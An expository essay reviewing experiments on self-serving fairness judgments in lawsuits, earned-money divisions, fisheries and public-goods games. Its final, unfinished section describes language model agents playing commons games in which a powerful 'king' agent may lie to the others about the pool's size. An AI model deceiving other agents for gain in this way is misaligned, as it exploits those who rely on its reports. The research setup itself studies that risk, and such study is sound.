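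By the time the talks began, everyone in both groups knew their role, had read the same file, faced the same fees and had the same reasons to bluff. The experimenters assigned the groups at random, so stubborn people were equally likely to be in either. The only systematic difference was whether people knew their role while they studied the case. If the pairs who knew their roles at that stage reached impasse more often, that knowledge must be the reason.

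The group that learned its roles late is also a neutral baseline, since any difference between its future plaintiffs and defendants was due to chance. Babcock and her co-authors expected this group's early judgments to persist after the participants learned their roles, because it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

According to Landeo, plaintiffs and defendants who knew their roles from the start differed significantly both in the awards they predicted and in the settlements they considered fair, and these gaps were larger than in the group that learned its roles late. The pairs who knew their roles early also took longer to settle and reached impasse more often. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) write in *Creating Convergence* that the participants who learned their roles late had shown no self-serving bias. Autor points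 out that the timing no longer seems to make a difference once the analysis accounts for how far apart each pair's judgments were, as one would expect if the timing affected settlement by changing those judgments.

But learning their role early may do more than change what people think is fair, since it also gives them longer to identify with their side, prepare arguments and commit to a figure on paper. And because people's forecasts of the award shifted along with their views of fairness, the test can't show which of the two hindered settlement. Someone who holds out for $37,000 may think the other side's offer is unfair, or may just expect the judge to award more.

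### Could optimism alone explain the impasses?

Under Shavell's condition, parties who care only about money can settle if the gap between their predicted awards is no larger than the fees a deal would save them. In the motorcycle case, these savings shrink as the talks continue. A deal at the first exchange of bids saves the two sides a combined $50,000. By the last exchange they have paid all their fees, so a deal saves nothing and any remaining optimism is enough to prevent it.

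*Creating Convergence* reports gaps between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions that can be compared with these savings. The experiment used the same case to test whether people settle more readily after listing the weaknesses in their own side's position. Among the 26 pairs that did not do this exercise, 35% failed to settle, and the plaintiffs' predictions were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants'. Across the whole experiment, the average gap was $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the 10 that didn't. The table shows how wide the agreement range would have been for pairs with these gaps if they had cared only about money.

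| Exchange of bids | Joint fees a deal would still save | Range with a gap of $6,562 (average of settled pairs) | Range with a gap of $21,783 (average without the exercise) | Range with a gap of $41,800 (average of unsettled pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50,000 | $43,438 | $28,217 | $8,200 |
| Second | $40,000 | $33,438 | $18,217 | None |
| Third | $30,000 | $23,438 | $8,217 | None |
| Fourth | $20,000 | $13,438 | None | None |
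| Fifth | $10,000 | $3,438 | None | None |
| Sixth | $0 | None | None | None |

A pair with the average gap among those that failed could still have settled at the first exchange, for any amount within an $8,200 range. Optimism alone was therefore not enough to cause an impasse for a typical failed pair. Some of the ten pairs may have had gaps above $50,000, and for them optimism would have been enough. Risk aversion would only have made settling easier.

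But optimism becomes a sufficient explanation if something else makes the first bids miss. At the second exchange, the range for a pair with a gap of $41,800 has disappeared. Ordinary haggling could easily cost a pair its first chance, since neither side knows how far the other would go and both hope for a good price. An aversion to unfair deals could do the same. In the linear model, where *b* is the strength of this aversion, the average predictions and fairness judgments from 1993 and the fees described by Autor leave no acceptable deal at the first exchange if *b* is above

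(50,000 − 14,527)/17,709 ≈ 2.0.

The threshold falls to about 1.4 at the second exchange and to 0.3 at the fourth, so an aversion far weaker than in the earlier examples would be enough to cause an impasse. The experiments are consistent with this explanation, but also with haggling followed by optimism. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to change people's views of fairness without changing what they expect from the court.

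The table also holds each side's predictions fixed, but the parties talked face to face for up to half an hour, and both knew that the other had read the same file, so they had some reason to revise their predictions. Those who did would find it easier to settle than the table suggests.

### Replications

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the role-timing test in a computer laboratory. As in the original experiment, participants who knew their role before they studied the case settled less often than those who learned it afterwards, but the effect was substantially smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which measures how far new data should shift belief between competing hypotheses, shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis that timing has no effect.

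They nevertheless call the replication a success, and argue that the Bayesian result reflects how much smaller the effect was under tight laboratory control. This is possible, because a small real effect can look more like no effect when the competing hypothesis predicts one as large as the original. But the data would also be unsurprising if timing made no difference. The replication weakly supports the direction of the original finding and gives good reason to doubt its size. Face-to-face talks may explain part of the difference in size, if indignation builds up more easily in them than in a computer laboratory.

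In Hippel and Hoeppner's analysis, timing also affected settlement, entirely through the weight people gave to each side's legal arguments. Thompson and Loewenstein had found biased memory but no bias in how people rated the facts they remembered, so the two experiments suggest different mechanisms. But Thompson and Loewenstein's participants rated only the facts they had recalled, while the motorcycle case uses a fixed list of 16 arguments, eight for each side. In the original procedure, participants rated these arguments after the talks. If a replication keeps that order, a failed negotiation may make people more partisan about the arguments, and what looks like a cause of impasse would then be an effect of it.

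Small samples add to the uncertainty about how often bias prevents a deal. Each pair provides only one outcome, so an experiment with dozens of participants may contain only a few impasses. The 35% impasse rate in *Creating Convergence* comes from nine of 26 pairs and has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 55%. Differences in judgment are easier to measure because every participant contributes a figure.

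Stark and Milyavsky repeated only this part of the experiment, with a much larger sample of 468 participants from 12 American law schools, who acted as lawyers for one side, not as litigants. All of them knew their role before they read the file, so the study did not test role timing, nor did it analyse any bargaining. The amounts were 50% higher than in the original case, to allow for inflation. The last column of the table divides each gap by the typical spread of individual answers, which makes the two studies comparable. The 2019 figures exclude participants who had first listed the weaknesses in their own case.

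| Judgment | Plaintiff's side | Defendant's side | Gap | Gap relative to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted award, 1993 | $38,953 | $24,426 | $14,527 | 0.42 |
| Predicted award, 2019 | $51,500 | $43,300 | $8,172 | 0.24 |
| Fair settlement, 1993 | $37,028 | $19,318 | $17,709 | 0.53 |
| Fair settlement, 2019 | $55,500 | $39,100 | $16,351 | 0.49 |

Relative to the spread of answers, the gap in fairness judgments was almost as large as in 1993, while the gap in predictions was about half as large and fell just short of statistical significance. The wording may be one reason. Participants in the original study were asked what a neutral third party would consider fair, which is close to asking for a forecast, whereas Stark and Milyavsky asked what participants themselves would consider fair, irrespective of the judge's award. Their study is therefore better evidence that a role can change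 people's sense of fairness even when it changes their expectations much less.

Participants who strongly preferred clear answers to ambiguity, as measured by a questionnaire, made more biased judgments of fairness. Only the 11% with the lowest questionnaire scores showed no significant bias.

### Students and small stakes

An impasse in the motorcycle experiment cost each side $2.50 in fees. People can afford to lose that much by turning down an offer because it feels unfair, but they might accept the same offer if their savings were at risk. Landeo describes the evidence on whether larger payments change behaviour in experiments as inconclusive. Babcock and colleagues report that results from the motorcycle case were similar when participants bargained for course grades. Grades matter more to most students than a few dollars, but the stakes are still much lower than in a real trial.

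Higher stakes seem less likely to remove the bias in people's judgments. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment by Engel and Glöckner in which students played prosecutors or defence lawyers in a criminal case and could earn 100 euros for accurately predicting the court's ruling. The money did not reduce the bias, which suggests that the students were not just careless or bluffing. However, the experiment tested predictions, and researchers cannot pay people for accurate fairness judgments in the same way because there is no agreed correct answer. In the motorcycle case, participants could earn a bonus only for their forecast of the award.

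Participants may also have behaved as they thought litigants should. Someone assigned to be the plaintiff might think the role calls for partisanship, and those who learned their roles early had more time to adopt that attitude. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but argue that paying people for their results gives them a reason to pursue a good deal instead of playing a part. This argument defends the bargaining results better than it defends the judgments of fairness, which were unpaid.

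Law students, who are closer to the people who handle real disputes, also make predictions that favor their own side. Spamann (2024) randomly assigned students to represent one side or act as judges in a classroom version of the American case *U.S. v. Newman*. After 40 minutes or less with the case, more than 50% of those representing the petitioner, the party that had brought the case to the Supreme Court, predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those representing the other side. The judges' predictions fell in between, which suggests that both groups of advocates had moved away from a neutral view.

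Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" because Engel and Glöckner found that the bias persists after people give up their role and no longer have a reason to favour that side. People may form a coherent story of the case as they read it and then keep that story. Such a judgment is still self-serving in the sense used here, since it shifts with the role of the person making it, but it doesn't require a wish to win. Removing a person's stake in a dispute after they have studied it may therefore come too late to make them impartial.

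## Experiments on dividing what was earned unequally

In the strike and motorcycle experiments, both sides could find support for their preferred answer in pages of ambiguous facts. When two people divide money they have earned, the facts may be as simple as the hours each worked. They can still disagree, because the hours don't determine which principle of fairness to apply. According to *Preferences for and Productivity Consequences of Different Fairness Paradigms of Income Distribution*, people's idea of fairness shifts from equal shares towards rewarding contributions when someone has earned the money.

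A person's role could bias this judgment in two ways. It could affect which principle they choose, so that Felix, who worked less, believes in equal division and Dora in proportional division. Or both could accept the same principle but apply it in their own favor, for example by each overestimating their own work. Averages can hide the difference, since an average between equal and proportional division may just mean that some people chose one and some the other.

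### Pay for ten hours' work

In *Fairness and Preference*, Messick and Sentis (1979) asked people to imagine that they and another person had done the same job, one for 7 hours and the other for 10. The one who worked 7 hours had earned $25. People who imagined working the 10 hours themselves thought $35.24 was fair pay for it, on average, while those who imagined the other person working the 10 hours thought $30.29 was fair. Only the role differed, so the $4.95 gap reflects self-serving judgments of fairness.

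Equal hourly pay would give $35.71 for the 10 hours, and equal total pay would give $25. Babcock and Loewenstein report that the answers clustered around these two amounts, and that the averages differed because more people chose equal hourly pay when they had worked longer. If everyone had chosen exactly one of the two amounts, the averages would mean that equal hourly pay was chosen by 96% of those who had worked longer and 49% of those who had worked less.

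In these figures, high contributors favoured proportional division but low contributors were evenly split, although researchers often say that low contributors favour equal division. The figures don't show which side was biased, because there were no neutral judges. Thompson and Loewenstein borrowed the phrase "egocentric interpretations" of fairness from Messick and Sentis, and argued that these arise when a situation is ambiguous enough to allow several views of what is fair.

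In a 1974 dissertation, the psychologist Eddy Van Avermaet studied how people divide real money. Participants filled in questionnaires and then received a sum to divide with another participant, who had supposedly left. Those who learned that they had worked longer and completed more questionnaires than the other kept a larger share, roughly in proportion to their work. Those who had done less on both measures kept about half. People who were ahead on one measure and behind on the other tended to keep more than half, whichever measure favoured them.

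The low contributors seem to have switched to equal division. Those with mixed results kept proportional division but measured contributions by the kind of work they had done more of. Nobody had to persuade an opponent, so they were not using these principles as bargaining arguments. But people might also have kept more than they thought was fair, so the sums alone are not enough to identify their principles.

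### Lottery tickets for unequal prizes

Two principles of fairness can compete even when nobody has earned anything. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) had pairs divide lottery tickets, where a player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a prize. One player could win $20 and the other $5, but neither could win anything if they failed to agree. Dividing chances instead of cash removed players' attitudes to risk from the problem, since anyone who wants to win should want more tickets.

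If players knew only their own prize, the obvious solution was to split the tickets equally. If they knew both prizes, another obvious solution was to equalize their expected winnings. Splitting the tickets equally would give them expected winnings of $10 and $2.50, but giving 80% of the tickets to the player with the smaller prize would give each of them $4. When players knew both prizes, agreements clustered around both solutions, and more pairs failed to agree.

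Players could exchange messages in these experiments. According to *The pernicious role of asymmetric history in negotiations* (Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015), which summarises the results, players with the smaller prize used the messages to argue that fairness entitled them to more than half the tickets. Both sides could appeal to equality, but one wanted equal chances and the other equal money. Players had a reason to choose the argument that helped them, so their messages do not show what they believed.

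### Claims that can no longer be met

Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, asked people privately what was fair. Forty-five pairs of students in Vienna played the heads of two departments in a firm. The firm's policy was to pay 1,660 points to whoever did better in a general knowledge quiz and 830 to the other. After the quiz, each pair rolled dice, with a 1 in 12 chance of receiving these salaries. Otherwise the budget fell from 2,490 to 2,050 points, worth about 15 euros, and they had 15 minutes to agree on how to divide it. If they failed to agree, they got only their fee for turning up.

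Once the budget had shrunk, the quiz winner had no more bargaining power than the loser. In earlier experiments with equally matched bargainers and no prior claims, almost everyone had split the money equally. Just before the talks, Gächter and Riedl asked each participant what division a neutral arbitrator would consider fair, and did not show the answer to the other side.

Winners said on average that they should get 64.0% of the budget, and losers said the winners should get 61.6%. This gap was only marginally significant. The most common answer was two thirds, the proportional division, and few people chose equal shares. Another 22 pairs answered before they took the quiz, so they had no side to favour. Their average was about 62%, roughly two points below the winners' and almost the same as the losers'. Most people on both sides accepted proportional division. The gap is too small to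 show whether a few of them chose a different principle or many applied this one slightly in their own favour.

Equal division may have been unusually hard to defend in this case because it would have given the loser 1,025 points, 195 more than the loser's full salary without any cut. Losers might find it easier to believe that equal shares are fair when they have no earlier promise to compare them with.

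Private judgments nevertheless predicted how people bargained. Losers who thought a larger share for the winner was fair also opened with more generous offers. Both sides opened by asking for more than they thought was fair. Winners who made an opening offer thought 66.7% was fair and asked for 71.6%, while losers who did so thought 61.1% was fair for the winner and offered 52.4%. In 23 of the 45 pairs, the shares that the two sides considered fair for themselves added up to more than the budget. These pairs took an average of 737 seconds to agree, compared with 435 for the others. Pairs whose views were further apart also made smaller and later concessions.

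In the average agreement, winners received 60.5%, or about 1,240 points, and losers received about 810. Losers would have received 830 without the cut, so winners bore nearly all of the loss. Only 11% of agreements were equal splits. Of the 28 messages in which losers appealed to fairness, 13 used their opponents' argument that the better performer should get a larger share.

The evidence linking fairness judgments to failed bargaining is weaker. Seven of the 44 pairs that bargained for real money did not agree. Their fairness judgments were 4.8 points apart on average, against 2.0 in pairs that settled, but with so few failures this difference could easily be due to chance. Gächter and Riedl argue for an indirect link, because the failed pairs began further apart and conceded less, and both behaviours were related to fairness judgments.

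The results from pairs who judged fairness before the quiz complicate this argument. Their judgments did not predict their offers, concessions or agreements. They also did not bargain more easily than the others. Five of the 22 pairs failed to agree, and those that succeeded took slightly longer. Gächter and Riedl suggest that people reconsidered what was fair once they knew their position, and then became committed to the new view. Alternatively, stubborn people may have named larger fair shares when asked just before the talks. Because the experiment had so little bias to remove, it is a weak test of whether removing bias prevents impasses.

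### Ideals held as a spectator

In the bargaining experiment by Luhan and colleagues, whose theory assumes that people settle for some fraction of their fair share, principles had less influence on offers. Seventy-two students in Germany first judged how two hypothetical people should divide money they had earned through effort, talent and luck. They didn't yet know that they would have to divide money themselves. Their answers came closest to

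- choice egalitarianism, under which people keep what they earned by effort and share the rest, for 26% of the students;
- meritocratism, under which they also keep what they earned by talent, for 44%;
- libertarianism, under which they keep everything they earned, even by luck, for 29%.

Nobody's answers came closest to equal division.

The students then earned money from a set of brainteasers, a tedious counting task and a coin toss. Each student bargained with five partners, for five minutes each. The two could chat and see how much each had earned from every task. If they failed to agree, neither got anything for that round.

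Many offers fit more than one ideal, for example when both partners had earned the same. Among opening offers that fit only one ideal, 70% of those by higher contributors were libertarian, and 52% of those by lower contributors were equal splits. The ideals people had expressed as spectators made little difference. When the ideal a higher contributor had expressed was not the most profitable one, 92% of opening offers followed the most profitable ideal and 3% followed the expressed one.

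Lower contributors were more moderate, proposing compromises between fairness principles where higher contributors had in effect picked the one that paid best. In the same kind of conflict, a third of lower contributors' opening offers followed their own ideal, only 7% followed the most profitable one, and most fell in between. On average, they asked for about three quarters of what they had earned and a quarter of what their partner had earned. Someone who had earned 10 euros and whose partner had earned 23 would ask for about 13.50, roughly halfway between keeping 10 and an equal share of 16.50.

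These offers could reflect changed beliefs or just tactics. After the bargaining, the students answered some of the hypothetical questions again, and fewer than half gave answers that still best fit the same ideal. The share of libertarians rose to 44%, and the share of egalitarians rose from zero to 10%. Some students may have changed their minds to justify what they had asked for, but people also answer such questions inconsistently for no particular reason.

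The students' beliefs about fairness rarely prevented a deal. There were 180 pairings over five rounds, and the analysis of outcomes includes 175 accepted offers, so about 97% of the pairings ended in agreement. Evidently, people who use whichever principle suits them can still compromise when the alternative is to get nothing.

### Earlier gains and losses

Dora and Felix might also disagree because of an earlier project in which one did well at the other's expense. In a 1993 experiment by Camerer and Loewenstein, buyers and sellers negotiated a sale, learned each other's limits and then negotiated the same sale again. Every pair agreed the first time, but a significant proportion failed to agree the second time. People who had made a poor first deal might have wanted compensation, or they might have been poor negotiators.

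Dezső and colleagues created the unequal history themselves. Pairs of participants in Budapest earned money together in a quiz, and whoever had answered more questions correctly received all of it. Given the questions, chance largely determined who won. Participants then earned more money in another quiz and had two chances to agree on how to divide it, each time stating their demands simultaneously. If their second demands still exceeded the total, the sum shrank by a fifth and a random draw divided the rest.

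When the same two people bargained again, 28% of pairs failed to agree. Only 9% failed when each loser instead met a winner from a different pair, and 8% failed among pairs who had split their first earnings equally. If the first attempt at agreement failed, losers facing the same winner again demanded 55% of the money on average, while those winners demanded 47%. Of these losers, 41% repeated their demand unchanged, compared with 14% of the winners. This suggests that losers wanted compensation, but the experiment did not measure what they thought was fair.

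In *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*, Dezső and Loewenstein (2019) added this measurement and made the history random. Both members of each pair completed a trivial task for 1,500 Hungarian forints (nearly 5 euros). In some pairs, a single coin toss decided which of them would be paid, so one person's gain was the other's loss. In the other pairs, each person had their own coin toss, and the comparison includes only those pairs in which one person won and the other lost. The two then took a quiz, learned what each had contributed to their joint earnings, and had three chances to agree on how to divide them. If they failed, the sum again shrank by a fifth and was then divided at random.

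The experimenters also paid people for accurate fairness judgments. Neutral judges had already read about the situation and proposed fair divisions. Before bargaining, participants stated what they considered their own fair share, and earned a bonus if they came within 10% of the judges' average. The bonus gave them a reason to set aside their own interests, although it rewarded them for predicting other people's views rather than for reporting their own. The table gives the average compensation each group considered fair, meaning the amount the loser should get beyond what he or she had contributed in the quiz.

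| | One shared coin toss | Separate coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Losers' view of fair compensation, as a share of joint earnings | 17% | 7% |
| Winners' view | 1% | 1% |
| Neutral judges' view | 23% | 2% |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 22% | 7% |

After a shared coin toss, the winners showed the bias. They thought the past was irrelevant, and their answers were 22 percentage points below the judges', even though they could earn money by matching them. Losers wanted less compensation than the judges would have given. Dezső and Loewenstein describe both sides' beliefs as self-serving, but the neutral baseline doesn't support this for losers who had lost directly to their partner. After separate tosses, the losers rather than the winners departed from the baseline, by about 5 points.

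For a pair with average joint earnings, the judges' 23% is about 480 forints. Fully equalising the result of the coin toss would have taken a transfer of 750 forints, so the judges would have made up about two thirds of the difference. They had no money at stake, which may have made it easier for them to be generous than it was for the winners.

Winners applied proportional division only to the latest quiz, while losers also wanted compensation for the earlier loss. In a survey after the bargaining, losers of a shared toss agreed more strongly than winners that the earlier earnings should affect the new division.

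A wider gap in fairness judgments also made impasse more likely. The linear model of aversion to unfair deals shows how large this effect could be. Without a deal, each side could expect 40% of the original sum on average. After a shared toss, the shares that the two sides considered fair exceeded the total by 16 percentage points on average. With that gap, no deal is acceptable if the strength of the aversion, *b*, is above

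(100 − 80)/16 = 1.25.

After separate tosses, the average gap was 6 points and the threshold was about 3.3. Many people might have an aversion between these values, strong enough to cause an impasse only when the history was shared. This assumes that people do not resent an unfair result from a random draw.

However, Dezső and Loewenstein estimate that the gap in judgments explains only 28% of the effect of a shared history on impasse. Part of the rest could come from a desire to get even with the person who had won. The estimate may be too low, because one answer per person is a rough measure of what people believe.

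### Shares in a new company

Kagan, Hyndman and Qi (2026), in *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining*, found a much wider gap than the one in Vienna. They assigned 290 participants to bargain as entrepreneurs or investors over the ownership of a new company. An investment of 200 units had a 20% chance of producing a company worth 2,200 and otherwise produced one worth 200, so the company's expected value was 600. The money came from one investor or from two who each had half. If the talks failed, investors kept their money and the entrepreneur received either nothing or 160 units, depending on the session.

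After the last round, participants stated what share a neutral arbitrator would consider fair for the entrepreneur. Entrepreneurs said 52% on average and investors 39%. The two sides could have picked different principles. Dividing the company equally between an entrepreneur and a single investor gives the entrepreneur 50%. But the investor could have kept the 200 units, so it is also reasonable to first give each side what it would have had without a deal, then divide only the expected gain equally. An entrepreneur who would have had nothing without a deal then gets 33%, and one who would have had 160 units gets 47%.

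The entrepreneurs' average is close to an equal division of the company, and the investors' average lies between the two results of dividing the gain. But both sides could also have started from a similar principle and skewed it in opposite directions. Some investors may have had an equal three-way division in mind, which would give an entrepreneur with two investors a third. The averages are consistent with all of these explanations, and without neutral judges they don't show which side was more biased.

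The experiment also provides little evidence on whether the gap caused impasses. With a single investor and ordinary shares, 17% of talks failed when the entrepreneur would get nothing without a deal, and 22% failed when the entrepreneur would get 160 units. Kagan and colleagues did not test whether pairs who disagreed more about fairness failed to reach a deal more often. They also asked about fairness only after several rounds of bargaining, so, as in the strike experiment, people may have adjusted their views to fit their deals.

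Participants also negotiated contracts that guaranteed investors their money back before the entrepreneur received anything. These contracts moved risk onto the entrepreneur, and participants thought the entrepreneur should get a larger share in return. When entrepreneurs had nothing to fall back on, the average share that participants considered fair for them rose from 41% to 47%, but the share they negotiated stayed at 41%.

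## Shared resources with unequal users

Dora and Felix cannot touch the hotel's money until both have signed an agreement dividing it. People who share a fishing ground or a pasture can usually keep using it without anyone's signature. So when fishers' claims about their fair shares add up to more than the total, they catch too many fish instead of ending up without a deal, as bargainers would.

A situation like this is a commons dilemma if each user gains by taking more of the resource, and all lose if all do so. When the users are alike, equal quotas are the obvious fair solution, however tempted people may be to exceed them. When they differ, at least three rules have a case:

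- Equal quotas. Nobody made the fish, so nobody has a better claim to them than anyone else.
- Equal percentage cuts. Everyone gives up the same fraction of their current catch, so the burden matches the size of each business.
- Cuts in proportion to past use. Those who did most to deplete the stock do most to restore it.

Governments often make cuts proportional to some measure. Reuben and Riedl (2013), in *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations*, mention European Union fishing cutbacks proportional to fleet size and emission cuts under the Kyoto climate agreement proportional to 1990 emissions. But choosing proportional cuts doesn't settle which measure to use.

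Suppose Marta, Ivo and Selma fish the same bay. Last year they caught 600, 200 and 400 tonnes. The bay can sustain a catch of only 900 tonnes a year, so the total has to fall by 300. Over the past ten years, Marta took 60% of the total catch, Ivo 30%, and Selma, who arrived recently, 10%. The table shows the quotas in tonnes.

| | Marta | Ivo | Selma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | 300 | 300 | 300 | 900 |
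| Equal percentage cuts | 450 | 150 | 300 | 900 |
| Cuts in proportion to past use | 420 | 110 | 370 | 900 |
| Each follows the rule he or she prefers | 450 | 300 | 370 | 1,120 |

Marta believes in equal percentage cuts, Ivo in equal quotas and Selma in cuts based on past use. Any of these rules would protect the stock if all three followed it. But if each takes the quota due under their own rule, together they catch 220 tonnes too much, although nobody means to cheat.

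Each of them can also blame the whole excess on the other two. By Marta's rule, Ivo took 150 tonnes too much and Selma 70. By Ivo's rule, Marta took 150 too much and Selma 70. By Selma's rule, Ivo took 190 too much and Marta 30.

All three prefer the rule that gives them the most fish, but this is weak evidence of bias. Long before she bought a boat, Selma might have believed that those who deplete a stock should restore it. A role-timing test could show whether people's roles produce such preferences. The overfishing is even weaker evidence, because Marta might think that 300 tonnes is her fair share and still catch 450, either for the money or because she expects the others to ruin the stock anyway.

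### A simulated fishing crisis

*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness in Asymmetric, Environmental Social Dilemmas* (Wade-Benzoni, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 1996, *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*) reports an experiment that simulated a real conflict over fish stocks and measured both fairness judgments and catches. The experiment compared an asymmetric version, in which the users were in different positions, with a symmetric one. Individuals gain from overfishing in both versions. But when all users are alike, the rules in the table above give everyone the same quota, so nobody can get more fish by choosing a different rule. If people overfish more in the asymmetric version, one possible reason is that it leaves room for disagreement about what is fair.

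Participants in a fishing experiment by Wade-Benzoni and colleagues overfished more when users were unequal than when they were equal, according to a review of commons experiments by Kopelman, Weber and Messick (2002), *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas*. In the unequal version, participants' views of fairness were egocentric, meaning that they saw the problem from their own position. Those with more egocentric views overfished more. Participants' views were less egocentric after they discussed the problem with each other than before.

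The link between egocentric judgments and overfishing is only a correlation, as in the early strike and lawsuit experiments, and greed could explain both the judgments and the overfishing. Kopelman and colleagues report that overfishing was also related to what participants expected the others to do. Someone who expects the stock to collapse has little reason to spare it.

The comparison between the two versions also doesn't isolate the effect of fairness, because unequal positions can make people more competitive for other reasons. The same review describes an experiment by Mannix in which the divisions of a company drew on common resources. When the divisions had unequal profit percentages, and therefore unequal power, groups used the resources less efficiently and found it harder to agree on a distribution. Members were also more likely to see their group as competitive and to pursue individual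 gains.

Discussion reliably increases cooperation in commons dilemmas, but it is similarly hard to tell why. Less egocentric judgments may be part of the reason, but discussion also lets people make promises. In an experiment by Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland that compared explanations, the results fitted commitment better than a stronger sense of group identity. As in the strike experiment, people may also adjust their idea of fairness to whatever they have just discussed or agreed.

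### Smaller claims and larger catches

Later experiments showed that fairness judgments and overuse can move in opposite directions. In *When perspective taking increases taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) led some participants to think about how other members of their group saw the situation. These participants said a smaller share was fair for themselves but took more of the resource.

One of the experiments, described in Epley's *Be Mindwise*, simulated the overfishing of cod in the North Atlantic. Participants worked in foursomes, with each person representing a different fishing group. They knew how many fish the stock needed to survive, how many each group could catch, and what other fishing each could turn to if the stock collapsed. They talked for 25 minutes about a fair solution, and then each stated a catch for the following year. The foursomes whose members had first considered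 what catch each of the others would think fair exhausted the stock fastest.

Epley attributes this to distrust. Fishers tend to overestimate how selfish others are, and imagining the others' point of view brings that belief to mind. In the invented bay, Ivo might reflect on Marta's situation, decide that 200 tonnes is enough for himself, and then catch 300 because he now expects her to catch 600. A researcher who saw only his catch would conclude that his sense of fairness had become more self-serving, when it had become less so.

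If users settle on a single rule for dividing a resource, their claims will no longer exceed the supply. *Cognitions and behavior in asymmetric social dilemmas* (2002) compared groups from Japan and the United States. The Japanese groups adopted equal allocation more often and were more cooperative. But they expected more cooperation from others, so trust may have helped them as much as the shared rule did.

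### Punishing people who follow another rule

Economists study the reverse of the commons dilemma in public-goods games, in which people choose how much to contribute to a shared project. Suppose three people have 20 points each. Every point contributed gives two of them half a point each and the third, the high-return member, three quarters of a point. The group gets 1.75 points for each point contributed, but contributors get back less than they put in, so everyone is tempted to let the others contribute.

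If all three contribute 20, the low-return members end up with 30 points each and the high-return member with 45. The high-return member can call this fair because everyone gave the same amount. A low-return member can reply that those who benefit more should give more. If the low-return members give 10 each and the high-return member still gives 20, everyone ends up with 30, so the high-return member loses 15 points and the others gain nothing.

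Reuben and Riedl asked students who were not playing to judge such groups as neutral arbitrators. For groups of identical members, 74% of their answers about how much people should give relative to each other favoured equal contributions. When one member had a higher return, the arbitrators did not agree on one standard: 29% of answers equalised earnings, 24% made contributions proportional to benefits, 16% made contributions equal and 31% fitted none of these rules.

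Another 210 people played for ten rounds in fixed groups of three. When members could not punish each other, contributions fell towards zero in every kind of group. Contributions held up in groups where members could punish by paying one point to take three from someone else. In some of these groups, one member had twice as much money as the others, and returns were equal for all. Rich and poor members largely enforced the same rule, and the rich gave almost twice as much (28.3 points against 15.4). When returns differed instead, members tended to enforce rules that suited their own position. High-return members gave 14.6 points on average and low-return members 12.2, a ratio that matches none of the main rules.

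Although punishment costs money, it is not necessarily a better guide than talk to what people believe about fairness, because in a group that stays together it can also be an investment. Each extra point a low-return member contributes earns the high-return member three quarters of a point, so a few points spent on punishment early on may pay for themselves. A player with no view about fairness could therefore punish in the same self-serving pattern.

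People who think they have done their fair share may also retaliate when punished. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflict and feuds*, studied groups whose members could retaliate against punishment. They created "normative conflict", a situation in which several plausible rules exist, by giving members different returns from the public good. Punishment was then much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a feud than in groups without such a conflict. The possibility of a feud helped to sustain contributions, but the cost of the feuds cancelled out the gain from the extra cooperation.

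This experiment varied whether the rules could conflict but did not sort people by whether they actually disagreed. Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020) did that in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, with 192 participants in groups of three and the same returns as in the example above. Before learning who would have the high return, all participants stated what each member should contribute. About a fifth wanted everyone to give all 20 points. Another fifth wanted 20 from the high-return member and 10 from each of the others, which equalises earnings. A further fifth chose a compromise in which the high-return member gave 15 and the others still gave 10 each.

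The researchers then grouped people with similar views in half the groups and mixed opposing views in the rest, without telling the participants. Members' views on how much more the high-return member should give differed by an average of 7.7 points in the mixed groups and 1.2 points in the like-minded groups.

The disagreement did not detectably reduce contributions. Over ten rounds, members of mixed groups contributed an average of 14.2 of their 20 points, and members of like-minded groups contributed 13.6. Given the margin of error, disagreement could still have reduced contributions by about 1.4 points, or a tenth of what people gave, but a much larger reduction is unlikely. The group's average opinion did matter, as groups whose members thought that people should give more did give more.

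Otten and colleagues attribute the result to tolerance. Members hardly punished a low-return member who gave 10 points or more, even if they thought everyone should give 20. They did punish a high-return member who gave only 10, which no common fairness rule would justify. Members apparently distinguished between someone who followed a different rule and someone who followed none.

These groups had an easier task than those of Nikiforakis and colleagues, because members never learned who had punished them and so could not take revenge on the right person. They also didn't know each other's opinions. The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, since members kept contributing in both, and the losses in the earlier one came from the cost of punishment and retaliation.

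Otten and colleagues also asked for everyone's views again after the ten rounds, and found little sign of self-serving judgments. Before the game, those who would get the high return thought that the high-return member should give 4.1 points more than the others, and those who would get the low return said 3.7. Afterwards the figures were 3.4 and 4.8. Both groups had moved in their own favour, but their judgments after the game did not differ significantly. The experiment was a weak test for low-return members, because they would end up with 30 points whether everyone gave 20 or the group equalised earnings.

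Tolerance of this kind may help a fishery less. If members of a public-goods group each follow a reasonable but different rule, the worst result is a somewhat smaller public good. Marta, Ivo and Selma would avoid a feud by respecting each other's rules, but they would still catch 1,120 tonnes from a bay that can sustain 900.

### Language model agents with unequal power

In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), language model agents play commons games in which one agent has more power than the rest. The games adapt an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people. Four agents, all running on the same model, share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. After each round, whatever is left in the pool doubles, up to a maximum of $120, so the agents can take half of it every round without shrinking it. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses.

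In the symmetric game, the agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king first announces the size of the pool to the others and may lie about it. For six of the eleven models, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per game.

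| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
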